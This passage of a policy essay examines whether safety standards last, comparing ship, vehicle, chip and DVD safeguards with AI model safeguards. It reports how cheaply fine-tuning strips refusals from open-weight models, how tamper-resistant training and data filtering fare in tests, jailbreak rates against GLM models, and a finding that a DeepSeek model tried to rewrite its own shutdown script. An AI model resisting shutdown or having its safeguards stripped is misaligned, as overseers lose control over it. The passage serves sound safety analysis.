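Prosecutors do catch some offenders. *Oily Water Pollution Prosecutions Continue* (2022), an article by the American law firm Blank Rome, describes two cases from that year. In May, a federal court in Delaware fined the manager of the tanker *Evridiki* $1.1 million and the ship's owner $2 million, and put both companies on probation for five years. In August, the manager of the cargo ship *Longshore* and the ship's chief engineer pleaded guilty to keeping false records about bilge water that had not gone through the separator. The manager agreed to a $1.1 million fine.

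The United States generally can't prosecute a foreign ship for discharging oil on the high seas, but it can prosecute the ship's operators for showing the Coast Guard a false record of the discharge in an American port. The evidence sometimes comes from crew members' phones, and American law allows courts to reward people who report violations. So investigators often learn from paperwork and witnesses whether a crew has been using the separator.

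These fines deter dumping only if the chance of being caught is high enough. The two companies in the *Evridiki* case paid $3.1 million between them. Ignoring inflation since Crist's study, a fine of that size would deter an operator who saves $400,000 a year by dumping if the chance of being caught each year was above 13 per cent. For an operator who saves $50,000, a chance of about 2 per cent would be enough. A ship that often visits American ports may well face a risk that high, but one that trades where there are few inspectors probably doesn't.

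### Diesel trucks and exported cars

Modern diesel trucks have filters and catalysts that clean their exhaust, and software that controls them. In 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that, over about a decade, people had removed or disabled the emission controls on more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks. This was roughly 15 per cent of the diesel pickups originally built with these controls. The agency expected the altered trucks to emit about 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes.

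Truck owners remove emissions controls because they are expensive to maintain and can put a truck out of service when they fail. Some owners also want more power or better fuel economy. The work usually involves changing the truck's software, so a business that has worked out how to alter one model can sell the same product to every owner of that model. Unlike the removal of a ship's tanks, the removal of a truck's filter therefore usually depends partly on something that can be copied, even though the filter itself is a heavy piece of metal.

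Manufacturers have tried to make the controls harder to neglect. Many diesel engines lose power if the driver lets the exhaust-cleaning fluid run out. This lowers the separability of the system, because the truck can barely move without the fluid. But software also controls the power cut, so someone who alters the software can avoid both the controls and the power cut. The cuts also slowed drivers who had followed the rules but whose sensors had failed. In August 2025, after complaints from truckers and farmers, the EPA urged manufacturers to make the cuts less severe.

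American enforcement has since weakened. In January 2026 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems. Tampering remained illegal, and the government could still seek civil penalties. The trucks and their filters had not changed, but the threat of prosecution that had helped keep the controls in place was gone.

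The catalytic converter has no software to alter, but people still remove it to sell the platinum and similar metals it contains. In 2020 Rob de Jong of the UN Environment Programme described how traders cut converters out of used cars before exporting them, for about $500 worth of platinum, and welded in a steel pipe instead. The programme counted about 14 million used cars, vans and minibuses exported from the European Union, Japan and the United States between 2015 and 2018, mostly to poorer countries.

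Catalytic converters spread partly because they made the air cleaner at home, but when an exporter removes one from a car, the extra pollution occurs abroad. Anyone who looked under the car could see that the converter was missing, but this protects nobody if the importing country doesn't check and the exporting country no longer cares.

### When the maker cheats or slips

A manufacturer can itself defeat a safety part, although the third premise assumes that it installs a working one and that the threat comes later from the owner. In September 2015 the EPA revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test. The cars cleaned their exhaust properly during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

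Volkswagen's cars had emission controls installed, so an inspector would have found nothing missing, and the cars would also have passed a laboratory test. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the problem by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, and in May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud.

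Because there are few car manufacturers, one company's decision put the software into millions of cars without their owners' knowledge. It also meant that regulators, once they knew, could make that company repair the cars or buy them back. They could not have done this if 11 million owners had each tampered with their own cars. Regulators can supervise a few producers more easily than millions of owners, as long as they check what the product does in normal use.

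Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, provides an example closer to AI. In February 2021 it launched a graphics card, the RTX 3060, that was designed to run at about half speed when it detected that it was being used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to keep the cards available for gamers. The limiter relied on the chip, the software stored on the card, and the driver, which is the program a computer uses to control the card.

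In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the restriction in some configurations. The company put stronger versions of the restriction on later cards, but by May 2022 miners could use widely available software to run many of those cards at full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which made the restriction largely irrelevant.

Nvidia's limiter was a commercial measure, with no inspectors or law to enforce it. It may be weak evidence of what a government could achieve with a chip designed for security from the start. But it shows that a restriction can depend partly on a physical chip and still fail because of a software mistake. Miners also had a strong motive to remove the limiter, since doing so roughly doubled what a card could earn.

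### What the failures have in common

The table compares the ballast tanks with the parts that people removed or bypassed.

| Safety part | What someone gains by defeating it | How an outsider could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Segregated ballast tanks | Part of $1,500 a voyage, less the cost of rebuilding the ship | By inspecting the ship in any port |
| Oily-water separator | About $50,000 to $400,000 a year from dumping waste | From false records or a crew member's report |
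| Diesel emission controls | Lower repair costs and sometimes more power | By inspecting the truck or testing its exhaust |
| Catalytic converter in an exported car | About $500 in metal | By looking under the car |
| Volkswagen's emission controls | Sales of cars that would otherwise have failed the test | By measuring exhaust on the road |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | About twice the mining speed | No one was checking |

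Several of the failures involved parts that depended on code. Code makes a part easier to disable without leaving a visible gap, and lets one person's method of disabling it spread to many owners. But the missing converters show that a part without any code can be just as vulnerable if it is easy to reach with a saw.

Most of the parts also belonged to someone who paid to keep them working and gained little from them. The shipowner pays for the separator, while other people benefit from the cleaner sea. The truck's owner breathes only a tiny share of its exhaust. Volkswagen is an exception because the cars' owners had no part in the cheating, but the company was in much the same position when it designed the cars.

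The failures also happened where few people were checking, or where they were checking the wrong thing. An inspector who sees a separator still doesn't know whether the crew used it last week. Ballast tanks are easier to judge because a tank with its own pipes is mostly effective once installed. A machine that someone has to switch on, maintain and supply with fluid can be installed and still do nothing.

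Embedding still has some value. If the EPA's estimate is right, about 85 per cent of those diesel trucks kept their emission controls, although many owners could have had them disabled. Most owners probably didn't think that was worth the money, trouble or legal risk. This inertia helps keep a part that comes with the product in place, but it doesn't help a rule that people must make a fresh effort to follow every day.

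### A limit that ships mostly obey

One performance standard has held up well at sea, which suggests that standards do not always need to be physically embedded to last. Since 2020 the IMO has limited the sulphur in ship fuel to 0.5 per cent, down from 3.5 per cent. The Maritime Executive's *Study Finds Major Drop in Ship Sulfur Emissions Following IMO Regulations* (2025) reports that a team led by the UK's National Centre for Atmospheric Science measured a nearly tenfold fall in the average sulphur content of fuel used in the open ocean. The team described compliance as "fairly good".

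Ships can meet this limit without new equipment by burning different fuel. They probably do so partly because their fuel can be checked. Suppliers keep records of what they sold, and inspectors can test a sample from the tank after the ship reaches port. Scientists can also measure the sulphur in a ship's exhaust from a distance. A discharge of oily water leaves much less evidence.

Performance standards don't always work this well, even for sulphur. Before 2020, many ships exceeded the old limit, although it was much looser. But the newer limit shows that suppliers and inspectors can sometimes hold a standard in place without a special part in the ship. Crist suggested a similar approach to fuel sludge. Ships using cleaner fuel would produce less of it, so their crews would have less to dump. As with unleaded petrol, the owner would have no separate safety part to maintain.

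### The corrected premise

The third premise should therefore be weakened to the claim that physical embedding keeps a safety part in place when its owner would lose more than they gain by removing or bypassing it, counting the risk of punishment. This is less likely if the part is expensive to keep running, if software can switch it off, or if nobody with the power to punish the owner ever checks.

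Ballast tanks are close to the best case. They were expensive to remove and cheap to run, there were few builders to supervise, and ports could detain a ship. The comparison with AI holds only if the chip shares enough of these features. A chip that sits in its owner's building and relies on updatable code for its safety functions at first seems more like the separator.

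## How safeguards are lost from models that anyone can download

The fourth premise is that people can remove software safeguards cheaply. This is true of the safeguards in most open-weight models today, but some software safeguards work differently and are harder to remove.

### Why refusals come off easily

Developers train a language model in stages. In the longest stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). Casper and colleagues cite evidence that most of a model's core knowledge comes from this stage. Developers then fine-tune the model on far fewer examples, so that it answers questions helpfully and refuses dangerous requests.

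This fine-tuning changes how the model responds but leaves the knowledge in its weights. If the pretraining text included papers on dangerous viruses, a model that refuses to discuss them may still contain much of what the papers said. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper which found that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. A little more fine-tuning can therefore restore the hidden abilities.

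A separate filter is even easier to leave out. For example, the AI company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A business that worries about what its chatbot might say can run Shieldstral alongside it, but someone who wants forbidden help will leave it out.

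Once the weights are public, the developer can do little about either problem. Sites that host models can take one down, which Bengio and colleagues say is a significant barrier to many casual users, though determined users can still find a copy elsewhere. The developer can also publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

Removing safeguards was already cheap in 2023. That year, researchers spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). In another of the several experiments the paper reviews, researchers removed a hosted model's protections through its provider's fine-tuning service, so the problem isn't limited to open weights. But a provider can close its service or screen what customers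 train on.

Most people who want a model without safeguards don't even have to pay to remove them, because they can download a version that someone else has already modified. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

### How few developers test for removal

Casper and colleagues checked what ten developers of popular open-weight language model families had written about safety in their documentation. They looked at each developer's most downloaded 2025 release, as of October that year. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in no more than three sentences. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a report on what the model could do after someone had deliberately retrained it.

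A developer may have run tests without writing about them, and models released since then may have better documentation. But the review points out that private companies currently have little incentive to do this work. It costs money, and any protection it produces will be limited.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the latest edition of a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, lists among its priorities testing open-weight models for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining.

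### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards harder to remove. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys 15 methods and sorts them into two strategies.

One strategy, anchoring, is meant to stop harmful fine-tuning from making progress. For example, the developer might simulate a short attack during training and adjust the model until that attack achieves little. The other, self-destruction, allows the harmful fine-tuning to work but is meant to make it damage the model's other abilities. Anchoring is therefore meant to raise *r*, the cost of removal, and self-destruction to lower *s*, the separability.

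Both strategies require the developer to guess how the model will be attacked. The developer prepares the model for an attack of a certain kind and length, and can do nothing more after publishing the weights. The attacker sees the finished model and then decides how long to train it.

To find out how much this matters, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the methods to four open-weight models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They then fine-tuned every defended model three times over on a set of 9,000 harmful questions and answers. They did this at three learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights, for a total of 72 runs. An automatic judge scored the models' answers to other harmful questions from 0 to 1, depending on how useful they were to someone with bad intentions. The team also tracked general ability with 600 ordinary test questions.

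All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at the start. Their harmfulness scores rose by an average of 0.37 points, with a range of 0.02 to 0.52. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527. An undefended copy finished at 0.528, so the defences had made almost no difference by then.

The effect on general ability varied much more. The table shows four of the runs at the highest learning rate.

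| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | General ability at release | General ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.393 | 45.1% | 53.7% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| VAA on Zephyr | below 0.07 | 42.5% | 37.8% |

It seems hard to predict from a method's design how it will fail. Vaccine left the attacker with a model that was both more harmful and better at ordinary questions. CTRAP is a self-destruction method, but Zephyr kept most of its ability when CTRAP was used. VAA is an anchoring method, yet it came closest to self-destruction on Qwen3, which finished with roughly the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

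VAA on Zephyr was the one clear success, but the defence lowered Zephyr's score on the general questions by about 24 percentage points, from 66.4 per cent, before anyone attacked it. A developer competing for users is unlikely to accept that loss. Zloczower and colleagues also can't say whether this defence would survive a longer attack. They ran each combination once, with one set of harmful examples, and did not test nine of the 15 methods.

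Other outside tests have had similar results. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their defences can resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best defence tested by outsiders lasts only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually after several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but it is still large enough that developers' own figures shouldn't be taken at face value.

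A self-destructing safeguard has to damage the abilities needed for the harmful task itself, not just make the model worse in general. A shipowner who ruined a tanker by removing its ballast tanks would have no tanker, but someone who downloads a model can strip the safeguard from one copy and keep another intact for ordinary work. They won't mind if the stripped copy can no longer translate letters, as long as it can still help with the weapon.

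### Leaving the knowledge out

Another approach is to prevent the model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the pretraining data.

When a safeguard works by keeping certain knowledge out of a model, an attacker has to find that knowledge and put it in, rather than just remove the safeguard.

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They compiled a list of suspicious terms and flagged every document containing at least two of them. One version of the filter discarded all flagged documents, which made up 8.4 per cent of the main training data. In another, they used a small model to check some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. This two-stage filter needed less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

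They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the rest on filtered data. To measure the dangerous knowledge safely, they used multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated tasks.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as defences added after pretraining could withstand. Bengio and colleagues also report a tenfold advantage for filtering, but warn that it may remove some of a model's useful abilities.

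The result is impressive, but 300 million tokens is less than 0.1 per cent of the 550 billion used to train each model. Casper and colleagues say that even fine-tuning for thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the computing required won't stop many attackers. They may have more trouble collecting enough of the right text, but the review says it is unclear how much this would hinder them. It probably depends on the subject, since published papers on viruses are easier to find than practical details that experts rarely write down.

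The models were also small and had limited knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it answered half of the biology questions correctly (guessing would get a quarter right). Larger models learn more from each example, so they might pick up dangerous knowledge from the few documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (late 2026) argues that leaving data out doesn't guarantee that a model will be slow to learn it later. It re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the arrangement of the weights could affect which model recovered fastest, even when it didn't affect the models' answers. The missing data may therefore not explain all of the measured resistance.

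Developers may be able to do better than filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and also actively pushed the model away from such text throughout pretraining. To reach the level of an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model that had only been filtered. The improvement is large, but the model was very small, and medicine was only a stand-in for dangerous subjects. The experiment also confirms that a filtered model can catch up if someone trains it on enough of the missing text.

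### What missing knowledge doesn't prevent

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, for instance through a search tool. A model trained without any material about a virus can still explain a paper about it.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts how a model processes harmful material, helped against attacks that supplied the model with documents. But circuit breaking is itself a trained safeguard that fine-tuning can undo. None of the defences tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

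Missing knowledge might still make a model less useful to such an attacker. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at searching the web for answers in their own field, and the same could be true of models. A model that lacks knowledge of virology might search for the wrong thing or miss errors in its sources. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

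The review finds that filtering can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field, but is much less effective against general behaviour such as writing abusive text. Models can learn that behaviour without specialised sources. Filtering has also failed on some very narrow scientific topics.

Hacking is perhaps the most difficult skill to filter out of pretraining data, because people use the same skills to break into software and to repair it. A developer that removed everything relevant to hacking from the data would probably have a worse programming model to sell. Some developers are deliberately teaching these skills. The Chinese company Z.ai had its GLM-5.3 model practise finding software vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Filtering the pretraining data does little good if the developer later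 trains the model to hack.

### Testing what a stripped model can do

A safety standard could instead assume that people will remove the safeguards. The developer would then have to show that the model isn't too dangerous without them.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned versions of the model as an attacker might and measured what they could do. Bengio and colleagues report that none reached OpenAI's threshold for high capability, which it defines as the point at which a model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm.

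According to Casper and colleagues, the same tests found that filtering had been ineffective on gpt-oss. If so, the model passed mainly because it wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous, whatever safeguards it had. This is an advantage of the test, because nobody can undo the result by removing a safeguard.

However, the result depends on how hard the testers try. After the release, someone may fine-tune the model more effectively or connect it to better tools. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied resistance to fine-tuning and know less about other ways of altering a model. OpenAI also tested its own product against a threshold it chose, so results from an outside tester with no stake in the release would be more convincing.

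Developers could also compare a model stripped of its safeguards with what people can already download. If existing models are just as dangerous, releasing another adds little risk. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up. Ten releases in a row could each pass because they are only slightly more dangerous than the last, even though the tenth would have failed a comparison with the models available before the first.

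Models will also fail a test of this kind more often as they improve. The test doesn't make a capable model safe to publish, so a developer whose model fails would have to keep the weights private or find a safeguard that lasts.

### GLM and the safeguards that were never there

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 shows how far current practice is from that standard. When the company released it in June 2026, it was probably the most capable open-weight model, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In tests by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, it was only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking tasks.

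The nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, The Next Web reports. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, although it had helped write the general framework for open-weight models by Tse and colleagues (2026).

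CAISI's evaluation was a little more positive. It found that GLM-5.2 would help develop software attacks but blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than the American models used for comparison. GLM-5.2 also appeared harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. The two evaluations may differ because they used different questions. CAISI adds that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those resist jailbreaking.

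GLM-5.3 followed later that summer, and Z.ai initially gave access only to selected security partners. By September the weights were public, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so they have an interest in the comparison, but their findings are in line with those of SaferAI and CAISI.

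These results mostly concern weak or missing safeguards, and only partly their removal. GLM-5.2 attempted SaferAI's tasks without needing to be fine-tuned first. Better tamper-resistance wouldn't have helped, because the model had hardly any safeguards to protect. The immediate problem with some of the most capable open models is that their developers haven't adopted a serious safety standard.

### How separable each safeguard is

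For a model used alone, separability is the share of its abilities that it keeps after losing the safeguard. The table gives rough values based on the evidence above.

| Safeguard | Separability | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filter | 1 | Not running it |
| Trained refusals | Close to 1 | Less than $200 in a 2023 experiment, or downloading a stripped copy |
| Tamper-resistant training | Usually high, but near 0 in at least one run | Usually no more than three passes through 9,000 examples |
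| Knowledge left out of training | Doesn't apply, as there is no part to remove | Retraining on a large amount of specialised text, or supplying the right documents |

The value for trained refusals is an estimate. General ability rose in the Vaccine run, which suggests that users can often remove safeguards without making the model less capable. The range for tamper-resistant training comes from small models and may not hold for larger ones.

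The fourth premise therefore holds for filters and ordinary refusals in any copy of a model that people run themselves, and for most of the tamper-resistant training that outsiders have tested. It is weaker where the model lacks knowledge that attackers need, because they have to supply it themselves, and the effort this takes depends on how hard the knowledge is to find.

If dangerous knowledge is filtered out of a model's training data, only one person has to retrain the model to restore it. Once that person posts the retrained model, others can download it. Filtering can therefore delay the first dangerous copy, perhaps for a long time if the material is scarce, but it does little to slow the spread of that copy.

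## Software safeguards that last: hosting, network checks and release decisions

Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so its safeguards stay in place. This is a problem for the fifth premise, that only hardware or compute can make a software standard last. The provider does own computers, but they don't need special safety chips. The safeguards last because the provider keeps every copy of the weights.

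### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had heavy safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find security holes before attackers do.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department did this by requiring a licence to export the models to any foreign person (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, the United States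 had applied such controls to AI chips but never before to a model.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had already objected that recalling models over such narrow findings would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

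On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter did not mention Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

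The case shows how much control a developer has when it keeps custody of a model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its users, changed the safeguards and brought it back, and no customer could keep using the old version. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the new filter would have applied only to users who chose to install it.

But the provider's government also gets much of this control. The order was meant to shut out foreigners but shut out Americans too, and Anthropic thought the evidence behind it was weak. If a safeguard lasts because one company can switch a model off, how well it is used depends on the judgment of that company and its government.

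Custody also did nothing to prevent the bypass. It usefully let Anthropic respond, but the company admits that it probably can't make any model completely resistant to jailbreaking.

### Where the users went

Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June, the day after the order. It published the weights three days later, according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes Z.ai's statement that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment", and reports that the company's shares rose by more than 30 per cent on the Monday.

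Graylin and Rosenwasser describe Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 as a response to the order. The marketing clearly was, but a model of that size takes a long time to train, so Z.ai would presumably have released it at around that time anyway.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, tried to measure how many users moved. It used traffic figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. The table shows four companies' shares of the text that users sent to models.

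| Week | Anthropic | Z.ai | DeepSeek | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 12.0% |
| 9–15 June | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 15.6% |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 11.6% |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 11.3% |

The post's figures don't really support its conclusion that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost. MiniMax, another Chinese company, lost 4.3 percentage points after the second week, more than Anthropic's 3.1, though no government had shut down its models. Total traffic also grew from about 24 trillion tokens a week to 32 trillion. Anthropic's traffic therefore rose from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable 5 came out to 5.6 trillion in the last week of June, when Fable 5 was unavailable. The zeros are also doubtful, since the post's daily figures for the older GLM-5.1 imply a share of nearly 2 per cent in early June.

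Some developers probably switched because of the shutdown, but a good new model at a low price would have attracted users anyway. Gordon notes that Chinese companies already had the four most popular models on OpenRouter the week before. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $50.

The longer-term effect may be larger, because businesses and governments now know that they can lose a hosted model in an evening. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Gordon, expected them to look at alternatives from outside the United States, including Chinese open models. If they do, strict control over a well-protected model could push some users towards models with hardly any safeguards.

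### What custody doesn't protect

Keeping a model's weights private protects only that model, and other developers can still build models with the same abilities. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind at hacking, which suggests that a provider's safeguards can keep a new ability from becoming widely available for about that long. The delay is useful if defenders spend it repairing software.

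Competitors can shorten the delay through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They don't need access to the original weights, and the new model doesn't inherit the filters around the old one. Anthropic said in a July 2026 statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that large-scale distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the most advanced American models. A provider can look for customers who seem to be doing this and close their accounts, but it can't take back the outputs they have already collected.

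A thief who copied the weights would end custody altogether. So would a provider that decided to publish them.

### How browsers enforce a standard

Some software standards last, even though anyone can change their own copy of the software, because everyone else refuses to deal with those who break the rules. The certificates that identify websites are the best example.

When someone visits their bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. The certificate carries the signature of a certificate authority, a company that is supposed to check who controls the site. The browser holds a list of authorities it trusts. If the signature doesn't trace back to one of them, the browser shows a warning instead of the page.

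In January 2017 a researcher found that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates improperly. Google, which makes the Chrome browser, first questioned 127 certificates and later at least 30,000. Symantec disputed this, but it couldn't force Chrome to accept its certificates. From April 2018 Chrome rejected Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and that October it began rejecting nearly all the others from Symantec's old system. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor.

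Google did this without a special chip. Symantec could still sign certificates, but they were worthless once browsers stopped accepting them. In terms of the earlier worked example, the chance of detection was high because browsers check certificates whenever they make a secure connection, and the penalty was losing almost every visitor. A user could alter their own browser to accept a bad certificate, but this would endanger only that user.

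Excluding Symantec was still difficult for browser makers. If Chrome had rejected every Symantec certificate at once, its users would have lost access to many legitimate sites, so Google spread the change over more than a year. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, postponed its final step because more than 1 per cent of the million most popular sites still hadn't replaced their certificates. The threat of exclusion was credible partly because a few companies make most of the world's browsers and could wait for sites to adapt.

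### How DVD protection failed

Film studios tried to control DVDs with software too. They encrypted the films and gave the decryption keys only to manufacturers who signed a licence. The licence required players to block copying and to reject discs sold for other regions.

In 1999 programmers extracted a key from a poorly protected software player and released DeCSS, a program that decrypted films on DVD. The studios could leave that key off future discs, but they couldn't change the discs they had already sold, and the encryption was so weak that others soon worked out more keys. DeCSS remained easy to find even after an American court ordered a hacker magazine to stop posting it. A Norwegian court acquitted Jon Lech Johansen, the teenager who had helped write the program.

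The owner of a DVD had the disc and the player at home and needed nothing from anyone else. The disc could not stop an unlicensed player from reading it. The person the standard restricted therefore controlled the machine that was supposed to enforce it. With web certificates, the browser protects its user from someone else's misconduct, so most users have no reason to disable the check.

### Which one AI resembles

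Someone who runs a downloaded model at home and asks it how to make a virus more infectious is in the same position as the DVD owner, because no other computer is involved that could block the request. This is the "no need for the network" case from the worked example, in which even being certain of exclusion from the network deters nobody.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are more like websites. An agent that books flights or makes payments needs the cooperation of airlines and banks, which could require each request to carry a signature from a provider that promises to maintain certain safeguards. A hosted provider can honestly make that promise because it runs the model, and someone running a copy with the safeguards removed couldn't forge the signature. If a provider broke its promise, the banks could stop accepting its agents, as Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's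 certificates.

Checking agents would be harder than checking websites because a bank can't tell from a request which model wrote it. An unsigned agent could pretend to be a person using a browser, so the bank would need to tell people from machines or make everyone identify themselves. A website's certificate also shows only who controls the site, and many fraudulent sites have valid ones. Similarly, a bank could learn from a signature which provider was responsible for an agent, but not whether the agent's latest instruction was harmless.

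Attackers can also keep two models, planning a crime with a stripped copy and booking their travel with a compliant one, so refusing the stripped copy barely hinders them. A network check works best on businesses that need to be identifiable and want to keep trading. It could make safeguards a normal condition of commerce between agents, where adoption would encourage further adoption, much as Barrett describes. It does little about biological weapons and is only a partial answer to hacking, since a hacker doesn't need the target's system to accept the model.

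### DeepSeek's conditions for release

A developer that never publishes a dangerous model doesn't have to worry about people removing the model's safeguards. Safety standards could therefore also govern the decision to publish. Few companies can train a leading model, so regulators would have only a few decisions to supervise.

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, one of the main Chinese developers of open-weight models, published a policy for this decision. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that a model now needs separate approvals for use on DeepSeek's own service and for the release of its weights. The company compares each model with its rivals, and gives it a separate rating, in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

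| Rating | Ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

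TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release without the filters that surround its hosted service. This is sensible because, shortly before the policy appeared, the research organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. However, with the filters off, the model still has the refusals trained into its weights. A realistic test would also remove those by fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

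The ratings depend on what other developers have released, so a model's rating can fall without the model becoming any safer. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that rates L3 for hacking and holds it back, and a competitor then publishes a stronger one. DeepSeek's model is now weaker than the best open-weight model, so it rates L1 and no longer needs the red-line analysis. One defense is that releasing it would by then add little danger. But this system lets the least careful developer set the standard for the others, and it allows the gradual build-up of risk that Bengio and colleagues warn about.

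DeepSeek also enforces the policy on itself. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own management, safety, legal, product and other teams. Liu (2026) writes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee can invite outside experts when needed, and doubts whether companies will keep such commitments when they conflict with commercial interests. Because the policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analyses for L3 models, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company has followed its own rules.

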